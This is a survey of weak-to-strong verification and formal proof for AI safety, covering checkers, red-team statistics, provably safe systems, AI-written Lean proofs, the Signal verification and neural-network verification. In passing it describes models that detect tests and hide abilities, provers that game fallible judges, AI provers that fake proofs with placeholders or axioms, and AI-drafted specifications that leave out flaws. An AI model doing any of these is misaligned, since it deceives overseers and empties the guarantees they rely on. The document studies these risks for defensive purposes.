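# Verifying stronger AI with weaker AI and mathematical proof: prospects and limits

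## What it means for a weaker system to verify a stronger one

In computer science, verifying a system means establishing that it has some stated property. In AI safety, the system may be more capable than anything available to examine it. People may be unable to follow how it reached an answer, and a smaller AI model may do no better. But checking a result can take far less ability than finding it, so a modest checker might be enough. In this setting, the *stronger system* is the AI system whose answers, programs, weights or actions need checking. The *prover*, often the stronger system itself, supplies a claim about that system and the evidence for it. The *verifier* is the program, model or person that accepts or rejects the claim, and it does not have to trust the prover.

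### Finding and checking

Suppose someone wants to find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8051. The simplest method is to divide 8051 by each prime in turn. The first twenty-two primes, from 2 to 79, all leave a remainder, but the next, 83, divides it exactly and gives 97. Checking the answer takes only one multiplication, 83 × 97.

Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can factor it without searching, because a difference of squares splits into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The person checking the answer doesn't need to know this trick. Multiplying the factors takes the same work whether they came from a trick, a long search or a lucky guess, and it would also reveal a lie about them. This kind of check is appealing for AI because the source of an answer may be both smarter than the checker and dishonest.

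The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. A laptop can multiply two random three-hundred-digit primes in well under a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in any practical time. Nobody has proved that this gap is as wide as it looks. In complexity theory, which studies how much work problems take, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. The P versus NP question is whether a computer could also solve all of these problems quickly. It has been open since the 1970s, and most specialists expect the answer to be no.

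Many claims have no such easy check. To prove that an opening move wins at chess, one would have to deal with every possible reply. No single successful run shows that a program never crashes, although one bad input can refute the claim. In an interactive proof, a limited verifier can check some of these harder claims by questioning a powerful prover over several rounds. But many questions people would like to ask a very capable system, such as whether an economic policy is wise, have no agreed procedure for checking the answer.

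### Four things to certify

Suppose an AI system more capable than its engineers works on a car's emergency brakes. A guarantee could be about four different things.

The smallest thing to verify is a single answer. The engineers ask the system for the stopping distance at a given speed on a wet road, and they check the calculation. If it is right, they know that one distance, but they still need to check the system's next answer.

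The system might instead write the controller, the program that decides when to brake. A proof can then cover every run of that program by showing that it commands the brakes in time for all speeds and distances in a stated range. This is the setting of proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that the recipient checks. The engineers learn nothing about the system that wrote the program, and that system might write a harmful program tomorrow.

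The third candidate is the system's weights, the numbers that training sets inside a neural network. Proving something about them usually means showing that the network's outputs meet a condition for every input in a stated set. Testing each input individually is infeasible because there are too many. For example, a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels holds 1.8 million values with 256 possible settings each, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits.

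Finally, we may want to verify the effects of the system's actions, for example that a car stops before it reaches a pedestrian. The mathematics then has to include a *world model*, a description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the car, this model has to cover the tyres, road, weather and other people.

A guarantee about one of these is not a guarantee about another. The controller may provably brake whenever the camera software reports a pedestrian, but if the software misses a man in a dark coat, the car will hit him even though the proof about the controller is correct. Proving the camera software correct would require a formal definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody has. A safe record on the road also would not show that the weights are harmless, because the car may never have met the situation in which they produce a bad output.

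### Proof checkers and model judges

In this field, "verifier" can mean two things, which differ so much that using one word for both can mislead. Describing them requires some terms from logic.

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. It is *complete* if a prover with the right evidence can get it to accept any true claim of the kind it handles. Neither property is enough on its own, because a verifier that rejects every claim is sound and one that accepts every claim is complete. Where safety is at stake, unsoundness is the worse fault, because it gives false assurance, while incompleteness means rejecting some good work.

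A *certificate* is evidence that a verifier can check without trusting whoever produced it. A finished sudoku is a certificate because anyone can check its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, compare it with the printed clues, and be certain that it is correct, even if a stranger filled it in. A doctor's note is not a certificate in this sense, because its value depends entirely on trusting the doctor.

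A *specification* is a precise, usually formal, statement of the property that someone wants proved. A program can satisfy a specification and still be useless if the specification omits a requirement. For example, if the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing requires the output to contain the items in the input.

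A mechanical proof checker works from a specification and a certificate. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language, and a small piece of the software, the *kernel*, checks every step against a fixed list of rules. The kernel could not find the proof itself, and does not need to be able to. If the kernel is sound, as its designers intend, what it accepts does not depend on the *capability gap*, the measured difference in ability between the checking system and the checked one.

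A weaker AI model can also act as a verifier. This *weak judge* reads the stronger model's answer and rates it without a formal proof. It can assess far more than the kernel can, including essays, medical recommendations and economic policies, but it makes mistakes, and these matter more than an accuracy figure suggests. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of false claims, independently of one another. A prover that submits twenty false claims then has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.95²⁰), whereas a sound checker would accept none, however many the prover submitted. A prover that learns from the judge's verdicts can improve its chances further by producing more of the kinds of false claims the judge tends to miss.

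Even a sound checker can't guarantee a result by itself. The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything that must be correct for it to hold. Someone who weighs a suitcase at home before a flight relies on the scales being accurate, on having read the right weight limit, and on nobody adding anything afterwards. A machine-checked proof about a braking controller likewise depends on the kernel, the specification, the hardware that runs both kernel and controller, and the assumptions about the car and the road. If the guarantee relies on a weak judge, the trusted base also includes the judge's reliability on cases of this kind, which is often in doubt.

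### Proof and testing

AI developers have begun to ask for something like certificates of their own training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It said the documents should ideally amount to safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called this an aspiration in September, but by 18 November it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to its next stage.

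A safety case is an argument, and its evidence need not be a proof. Much of what OpenAI describes is testing. For example, teams of its strongest models try to break out of the company's isolated training environments to see whether the barriers hold. What such testing can establish depends partly on arithmetic.

If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 passes and no failures, the true rate could still be about 0.03%, or 300 failures a day for a system that handles a million requests daily.

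Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to red-teaming, the practice of trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the rate of harmful output. Kaur also calculates that a model that produces harmful output one time in a hundred has less than a 5% chance of passing every prompt once there are 299 of them. For a rate of one in ten thousand, the test needs 29,956 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur audited had 2,100. A clean result is therefore solid evidence about common failures but provides little about rare ones, which include the catastrophes people most want to rule out.

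These figures also assume that the tests are independent, but test writers tend to produce many variants of one template. If each template has 25 variants and their results have a modest correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction implies that 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is harsher. It argues that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but, as currently practised, yields no concrete assurance of safety and no quantifiable results about risk. Kaur's bounds show that quantifiable results are possible in principle, but Kaur's view of current practice is close to CSET's. In nine public documents from AI developers, only one measured harm rate came with exact counts of both failures and trials.

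However many tests are run, the bound is guaranteed only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones. A formula that Leonhard Euler studied, n² + n + 41, shows how badly it can fail elsewhere. The formula gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a tester who draws from that range can run ten million tests without seeing a failure. At n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41, and among very large n almost every result is composite. Kaur makes the general point that without some assumption linking the test inputs to the inputs in actual use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

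A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which can make the gap between test and use worse than chance sampling would. Kaur argues that if the model then follows a single strategy for all test prompts, that strategy limits how much information testers can extract, however many prompts they use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) similarly conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because testers may have failed to draw an ability out.

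Better testers help, up to a point. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Matching that reduction would take about 4,400 passive prompts when the two candidate harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. But testers have to measure the 90% figure on a model known to be dangerous, and it will be too optimistic if the target model hides its abilities better than that model did. This is a serious worry when the target is also the more capable of the two.

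A proof covers every case instead of a sample. In Euler's formula, n² + n + 41, the first two terms equal n × (n + 1), a product of two neighbouring whole numbers. One of them must be even, so the product is even, and adding 41 always gives an odd number. This holds for every whole number n, including numbers too long for anyone to write down. But the proof shows only that the results are odd. It is almost no help to someone who needed them to be prime, and rechecking it would never reveal the problem, because the mistake was choosing the wrong property to prove.

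Anyone who proposes using a weaker system to verify a stronger one therefore has to specify exactly what is guaranteed, who or what does the checking, and what people must assume for the guarantee to hold.

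## Untrusted AI and a trusted proof checker: from the 2023 proposal to verified software

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that an AI of human ability or beyond should run only as software that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets people's requirements. A small program would check the proof. The AI that writes the software and the proof could be dishonest, because a sound checker rejects any proof with a false step.

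### The 2023 proposal

In this scheme, AI discovers the algorithm, writes the code and proves that the code meets the specification. People write the specification with help from AI and keep control of the proof checker.

The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length in symbols, but a checker only has to go through a finished proof once. One checker for Metamath, a long-established proof system, is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A person who understands those 300 lines and the specification does not need to understand the code being verified or its proof.

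Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to shrink the search for a proof by splitting the proof into lemmas. If each extra symbol doubles the number of candidates, there are about a trillion candidates for a 40-symbol proof, but only about two million in total for two 20-symbol lemmas. A prover that finds the right place to split therefore avoids almost all of the search.

The safe software is *proof-carrying code*, which they define as software that produces, on demand, a proof that it meets certain formal specifications. It would run on *provably compliant hardware*, such as a graphics processor that runs only programs with a valid proof. *Provable contracts* would extend the idea to other machines. For example, secure hardware inside a DNA synthesiser would check that an order satisfies a safety rule before the machine made it. Further contracts would control changes to the rules, perhaps by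 fixing a voting procedure. All this hardware would need proofs about physical devices under attack, which are much harder to get than proofs about programs. A software version is closer to being practical. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents supply Lean proofs that they are keeping their commitments. Any model may write a proof, but the system accepts only correct proofs.

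The most capable AI systems are neural networks, and Tegmark and Omohundro thought the inner workings of language models were too messy to verify easily. They wanted to use networks for learning and then replace them with ordinary code. A network learns well because training can adjust its weights in small steps that reduce its error, while a search through ordinary programs can't be guided this way. But Tegmark and Omohundro argued that once the network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could carry it out just as efficiently.

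They saw two ways to get that code. The AI could write down what it knows, as a physicist writes down a law of motion, but they conceded that this might take a system of human-level ability, and some researchers think it would be too late to start then. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the weights and recover the algorithm, which would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. As a test problem, they suggested training a network to sort lists and then recovering its sorting algorithm. They gave no example of recovering an algorithm from a network anywhere near the size of a language model, and this is the least developed part of the plan.

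The claim that this is the *only* path to controllable AI is weaker than the plan itself. It rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reasoned that, since computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a malicious AI may find. But a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to write, so engineers can lack a proof for a system that has no flaw. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, and a proof that went through them one by one would never finish.

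### Necula's proof-carrying code

George Necula developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s, partly with Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University. An early example was the packet filter, a small program that picks out certain network messages. It runs fastest inside the core of an operating system, where one bad memory access can crash the whole machine, so the owner has good reason to distrust a stranger's filter.

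The owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may read only the current message and write only to its own scratch memory. The programmer sends the machine code with a proof. The owner's computer works out from the code what the proof must establish, such as that every address the code reads lies inside the message, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that. If someone tampers with the code on the way, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy. A filter that passes needs no further checks on its memory use, so it can run at full speed.

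Tegmark and Omohundro credit Necula's 1998 thesis and say that early applications checked properties such as type safety, which prevents a program from treating one kind of data as another. One such property can serve thousands of programs. The 2023 proposal asks for much richer properties, such as that a messaging program keeps its messages secret, and somebody has to write these down for each kind of program.

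### A sorting program and its proof

Specifications are tricky to write even for a program that sorts numbers. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. If the output must also be as long as the input, a program that returns only zeros still passes. If the output must also contain the same values as the input, a program can still turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 1, 3, because the specification doesn't say how many times each value must appear.

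A specification without these gaps requires that, for every input list, each item in the output is no larger than the next and each value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input.

Insertion sort is a simple program that meets it. The program returns an empty list unchanged. For any other list, it sets the first item aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and then inserts the item just before the first value that is at least as large, or at the end if there is no such value.

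The proof has to cover lists of every length, so it works by induction. The program handles the empty list correctly. The next step is to show that if it sorts every list of n items correctly, it also sorts every list of n + 1 items correctly. Given n + 1 items, the program sets aside an item x and sorts the other n. Putting x back adds one x and removes nothing, so the counts match the input. Every value before x is smaller than x, because the program passes over only smaller values. The value just after x, if there is one, is at least as large as x, and the later values are at least as large as that one, since the n items were already in order. The longer list is therefore in order. In Lean, the kernel would check each of these steps. Nobody could write such a proof for the program that returns an empty list, because the counts are wrong whenever the input has any items.

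Even this specification sets no limit on running time. A program that tries every ordering until it finds an ascending one satisfies both conditions, but twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

### AI that writes the code and the proof

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models could write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct, as the proposal requires. They call this *vericoding*, and they collected 12,504 specifications. In one task, the model must write a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the sum of the two inputs. The model has to work out how to carry digits and then prove that its method always works.

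The benchmark uses three languages, Dafny, Lean and Verus, the last of which is a tool for programs written in Rust. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the logical reasoning, and the author adds hints where it gets stuck. The solver is a large program and is part of the trusted base. In Lean, the author has to supply a complete proof, but only the small kernel has to be correct.

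Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after a failed attempt. The researchers stopped the models from editing the specifications and searched every solution for known ways around the checker, such as Lean's placeholder "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof compile. The success rates cover the tasks that passed quality checks, except about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, which the researchers counted separately.

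| Language | Specifications collected | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus (Rust) | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Newer models have since overtaken all nine. Progress was already quick on an older test, DafnyBench, where the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025. But as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out, DafnyBench only tests whether a model can restore missing hints in an existing program. The vericoding tasks are also small, and most can be solved in under a hundred lines.

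The most important result for the 2023 proposal came from a random sample of the successes, in which Bursuc and colleagues judged that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were bad translations from a different language. In about a quarter of the sampled successes, then, the model had correctly solved a task that the benchmark was not meant to include.

AI-written proofs now cover real software as well. *ProofStudio* (2026) reports that Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points (functions that other programs call) in 123 open-source libraries never crash. Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs. They hold for inputs up to stated limits and under stated assumptions about how the code executes. They are not evidence that the libraries return correct results, since a function can return a wrong answer without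 crashing.

### Mathematics without referees

In pure mathematics the specification is the theorem, and experts usually agree on the statement of a famous open problem. This makes mathematics a good place to try out an untrusted prover.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind published AlphaProof Nexus, which joins language models to Lean in a loop. The model proposes a proof, Lean rejects any step that does not follow, and the model uses the error to try again (deeptechstars, *Formal verification, explained*). The system edits marked regions of a Lean file. Some regions hold the proof, and others let the system choose a value within the statement, such as whether the conjecture is true or false (*h1*, 2026). It cannot change the rest of the theorem to make the proof easier.

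*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine of the 353 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that an open-source collection then held in Lean. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* calls the system's work autonomous, and no referee had to go through the arguments. But software had translated the 492 conjectures into Lean, and if it mistranslated one, the kernel would still accept a proof of the mistranslated version. The checker can also run out of time. *h1* describes a newer prover whose attempts at Erdős problem 125 all hit a Lean timeout.

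OpenAI released ten AI-written results with Lean proofs in August 2026. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found in the company's own records that no human expert in the field had checked whether the formal statements expressed the intended claims. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without them might contain errors. It later withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error broke one argument and two proofs that depended on it. Lean's kernel can catch such an error only in steps that someone has formalised.

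In the largest case so far, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts the proof at about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops the language, said that it had run the code through the checker and had full confidence in the proof. Mathematicians can at least inspect the statement that the kernel accepted as proved, which takes only a few lines once the definitions are in place.

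### The Signal protocol

No such short statement exists for a secure messaging system. Signal's protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and other apps. Two projects in 2026 set out to prove that it protects those messages.

The Beneficial AI Foundation, with which Tegmark works, announced the first project in April together with Signal and the Lean FRO. The project, called Signal Shot, aims to verify both the protocol and its Rust code (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan 2026) presents it as a challenge to the wider community. In the plan that Tegmark (2026) showed, volunteers and researchers would separately prove that the abstract protocol is secure and that individual functions are correct. They would then connect these proofs, and finally deal with whole sessions and combinations of protocols. Aeneas, which Lean FRO (2026) lists among the project's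 components, translates the Rust code into Lean, so the guarantee also depends on that translation being correct.

The work was far from finished by June. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *PQXDH in Lean* still marked the main security theorem for PQXDH as incomplete. PQXDH is the procedure two people use to first agree on a secret key. The theorem assumes an attacker who can read, block and alter every message but cannot break the underlying encryption.

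Google DeepMind announced its own result on 10 November. Its system, AlphaProof Code, had taken four weeks to prove several security properties of libsignal, Signal's core encryption library. These include keeping messages confidential, authenticating the people who exchange them, and protecting messages sent before and after an attacker briefly gains access to a device. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers and AI models wrote the specifications together and that human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs, audited them and marked 1% of the codebase for human review.

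The team verified the machine code for Arm processors instead of the Rust source. A proof about the source would miss any error the compiler introduced when turning that source into machine code, but such an error would make DeepMind's proof fail. But the guarantee depends on a Lean description of the processor, its memory and the Linux operating system, and agents wrote the first version of that description. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol and 5.3 million on the machine instructions.

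Libnanews' *Signal* notes that DeepMind's proofs assume the lowest-level cryptographic components are correct, and that they apply to one Linux build of the library, not to every phone or to the Signal app. Tom's Hardware adds that the proof probably would not reveal code slipped into the app to copy messages elsewhere. The four-week figure also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, says that Signal's own earlier verification work sped up the analysis, and that Google has not disclosed the cost. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, describes how the company Cryspen had analysed parts of the protocol with Signal since 2023.

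The researchers tested their specifications by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases AlphaProof Code proved that the altered version was insecure. This proof would have been impossible if the specification were too weak to detect the bug, so the test is good evidence that the specifications catch these two flaws and slight evidence that they catch others. The team said it had spent most of its effort on specifications, and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove."

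### What can fail after a proof passes

A Lean file can compile without proving what its author claims. An author can declare any statement an axiom, and every theorem follows from an axiom that 0 equals 1. *AXLE* (2026) describes a stricter checker that allows only the three axioms of Lean's standard library and compares the theorem with a separately stored copy. This checker does not defend against files whose code installs unchecked statements in Lean's memory, and *AXLE* points to slower but stronger tools.

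AI provers do take shortcuts of this sort, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system that helps to prove that time-critical software meets its deadlines, does not accept an agent's claim of success or a successful compilation as evidence of a proof. A separate process checks that the agent left the lemma unchanged and that the proof contains only commands for building or inspecting a proof. The auditing script has not yet been proved correct, so it is part of the trusted base.

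Kernels have bugs too. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who build verified versions of Rocq's checker, wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq. Lean has also had bugs. If a flaw lets a prover prove one false theorem, the prover can derive any statement from it, and an AI that makes millions of attempts may hit on the flaw by accident. Programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages to compare the results, since a mistake in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Proving a kernel correct also helps, but something then has to check that proof.

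A valid proof can also miss a bug if it assumes a machine that differs from the real one. Binary search finds an entry in an ordered list by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain the entry. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Jon Bentley published a version with an argument for its correctness. It found the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and halving the sum. This works if integers can be arbitrarily large, but in a very long list the sum can exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in a standard 32-bit integer, and the computer then produces a negative position. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that his own binary search in Java's standard library had contained the same bug for about nine years. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so a program with the faulty line could pass verification in Dafny. Verus requires a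 proof that the sum fits, and Bursuc and colleagues give this as one reason for its lower success rates.

Such errors survive in carefully verified systems. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported sixteen bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. They were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected the proved parts to the outside world.

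A theorem can be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, any claim about all even primes greater than two is true, because there are no such numbers. Similarly, every program satisfies a specification with contradictory assumptions, so proving that a program satisfies it protects nobody. Asking for one concrete input that meets all the assumptions exposes this mistake.

Finally, the chip may not behave as described. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor, a component that stores charge, in the circuit. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. The proof for a verified program on that chip would still be valid, but it wouldn't protect the program from this attack.

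### When AI helps to write the specification

If a capable AI drafts the specification as well as the code, it can leave out a requirement that its code violates. The proof can then be valid even though the code is flawed. An AI asked for a secure messaging program might specify that nobody can read a message in transit and say nothing about copies left on the phone. People would then have to trust the AI, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls for special care before letting AI produce both specifications and proofs. This practice has already begun. Models helped to write the Signal specifications, and OpenAI released its ten results in August without having an expert check the formal statements.

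Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated part of this. They wanted humans to keep control of the specifications, with AI helping to make sure that nothing important is missing. People would have to understand only the specification and the checker. They answered the complaint that nobody can formalise "don't harm humans" by saying that work can start with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials.

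The reply is stronger than it may look, because specifications are short compared with proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* reports that statements made up 0.263% of the Lean code in OpenAI's August release. One contested statement ran to 223 lines, which the paper describes as an afternoon's work for the right reader. For Signal, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, compared with about 6.5 million lines of proof. At 223 lines an afternoon, one reader would need 117 afternoons for the specification and machine description, which is slow but possible, and about eighty years for the proofs.

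But finding an error in a text is easier than noticing that something is missing. Someone who could list every requirement from memory would hardly need the AI's help, and Tegmark and Omohundro do not explain how anyone else would catch a deliberate omission by an assistant that understands the system better than they do. Engineers can reduce the risk by asking a different model to attack the draft, putting known bugs back into the code, or running the program on many random inputs and looking for behaviour that the specification allows but nobody wants. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also suggests rechecking a random sample of comparisons between formal and informal claims to estimate how often the reviewers are wrong. All of these are tests, so they can easily miss rare or deliberately hidden faults.

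Even with a complete specification, the proof certifies only the program, so the theorems about libsignal would hold whatever aims DeepMind's agents had. That is what a user of such software needs, since the code does the same thing whoever wrote it. But much of what people now ask of AI never becomes a separate program. When a model answers a medical question or operates a computer for someone, its weights produce the behaviour directly. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed turning the network into ordinary code. Until someone does that for a capable model, a guarantee about its behaviour has to be a theorem about the weights themselves.

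## Proving properties of a neural network: the aircraft collision-avoidance case

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved theorems of this kind for 45 small neural networks that advise an unmanned aircraft whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. Researchers call such proofs *neural network verification*. The networks were a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that otherwise looks up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. Engineers had trained them to imitate the table in a few megabytes, but testing could not show that their advice was safe on untested inputs.

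### The networks and one property

Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction in which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak left, strong left, weak right, and strong right turn. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score. Between its inputs and outputs, the network has 300 units in six layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Each network has about 13,000 weights.

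One of the proved properties is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Written as inequalities, the inputs it covers are:

- distance: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- direction of the intruder, where 0 is straight ahead: −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians
- heading of the intruder, where π means flying the opposite way: 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π radians
- speeds: v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960 feet per second

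The property to prove is that y₁, the score for "clear of conflict", is not the lowest score, written as y₁ > min(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅). A verification tool looks for a counterexample, an input in this range for which y₁ is the lowest score. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

This is a modest guarantee, because a network that lacked it would be useless. The two aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so unless one is well above the other they are less than a second from colliding. The proof also doesn't show that following the advice prevents a collision, because that depends on how aircraft move, which is not part of the network.

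### Bounds and cases

Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and someone wants to prove that y ≤ 1.5. The claim is true because y is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1, but a tool has to prove it from the formula.

*Bound propagation* computes a range for each unit and carries the ranges forward through the network. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound neither proves nor refutes the claim. It is too high because it allows both units to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

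*Case splitting* removes this error. If x is at least 0, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0, so y ≤ 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives −x, so again y ≤ 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these bounds are added, so the sum of the two ReLUs is at most 1. But each bound is loose in the middle (at x = 0 it gives 0.5 where the ReLU gives 0), and over many layers the error can accumulate until the final bound is useless.

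The leading tools therefore combine bounds with splitting in a method called *branch and bound*, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The tool first computes the margin by which the bounds satisfy the claim. With plain ranges, the margin in the example is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Since this is negative, the tool picks a unit, splits the problem according to whether that unit's input is negative, and computes new bounds for each half. Both halves of the example have a margin of 0.5, so the proof is finished. In a larger network, the tool keeps splitting the cases whose margin is still negative.

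Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities or to show that there are none. It gives each unit two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. At first, these values may violate the ReLU function. Reluplex repairs the violations one by one, splitting a unit into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues found that this let them ignore many of the ReLUs altogether. Earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

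Splitting can still require an infeasible amount of computation. A unit needs no split if the bounds already determine its sign, but every other unit can double the number of cases, so n undecided ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300. Real searches usually stop far sooner. For five small image classifiers, Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems.

### Why no method is fast on every network

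Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would settle the P versus NP question. They proved this by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that every problem in NP translates into a puzzle of this form.

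A simple version of the network has one input between 0 and 1 for each letter, with 1 standing for true. For the condition "A or B or not C" it has the unit ReLU(c − a − b). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit gives 1 if the condition fails (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 otherwise. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, the network also computes a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each letter, which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output is the sum of all these terms, which is zero when the inputs solve the puzzle and positive otherwise. Proving that the output is always positive therefore amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

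A weak verifier can check a claimed violation by running the network once on the offending input. Checking that the property holds can be much harder, because the natural certificate is the whole tree of cases, which can be exponentially long. Most specialists expect that for some networks no short certificate exists. Checking an answer can therefore take about as much work as finding it, unlike in factoring.

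### What the tools could prove in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared tools every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, which ended in July. The regular track had 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. In the 2025 round, participants had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

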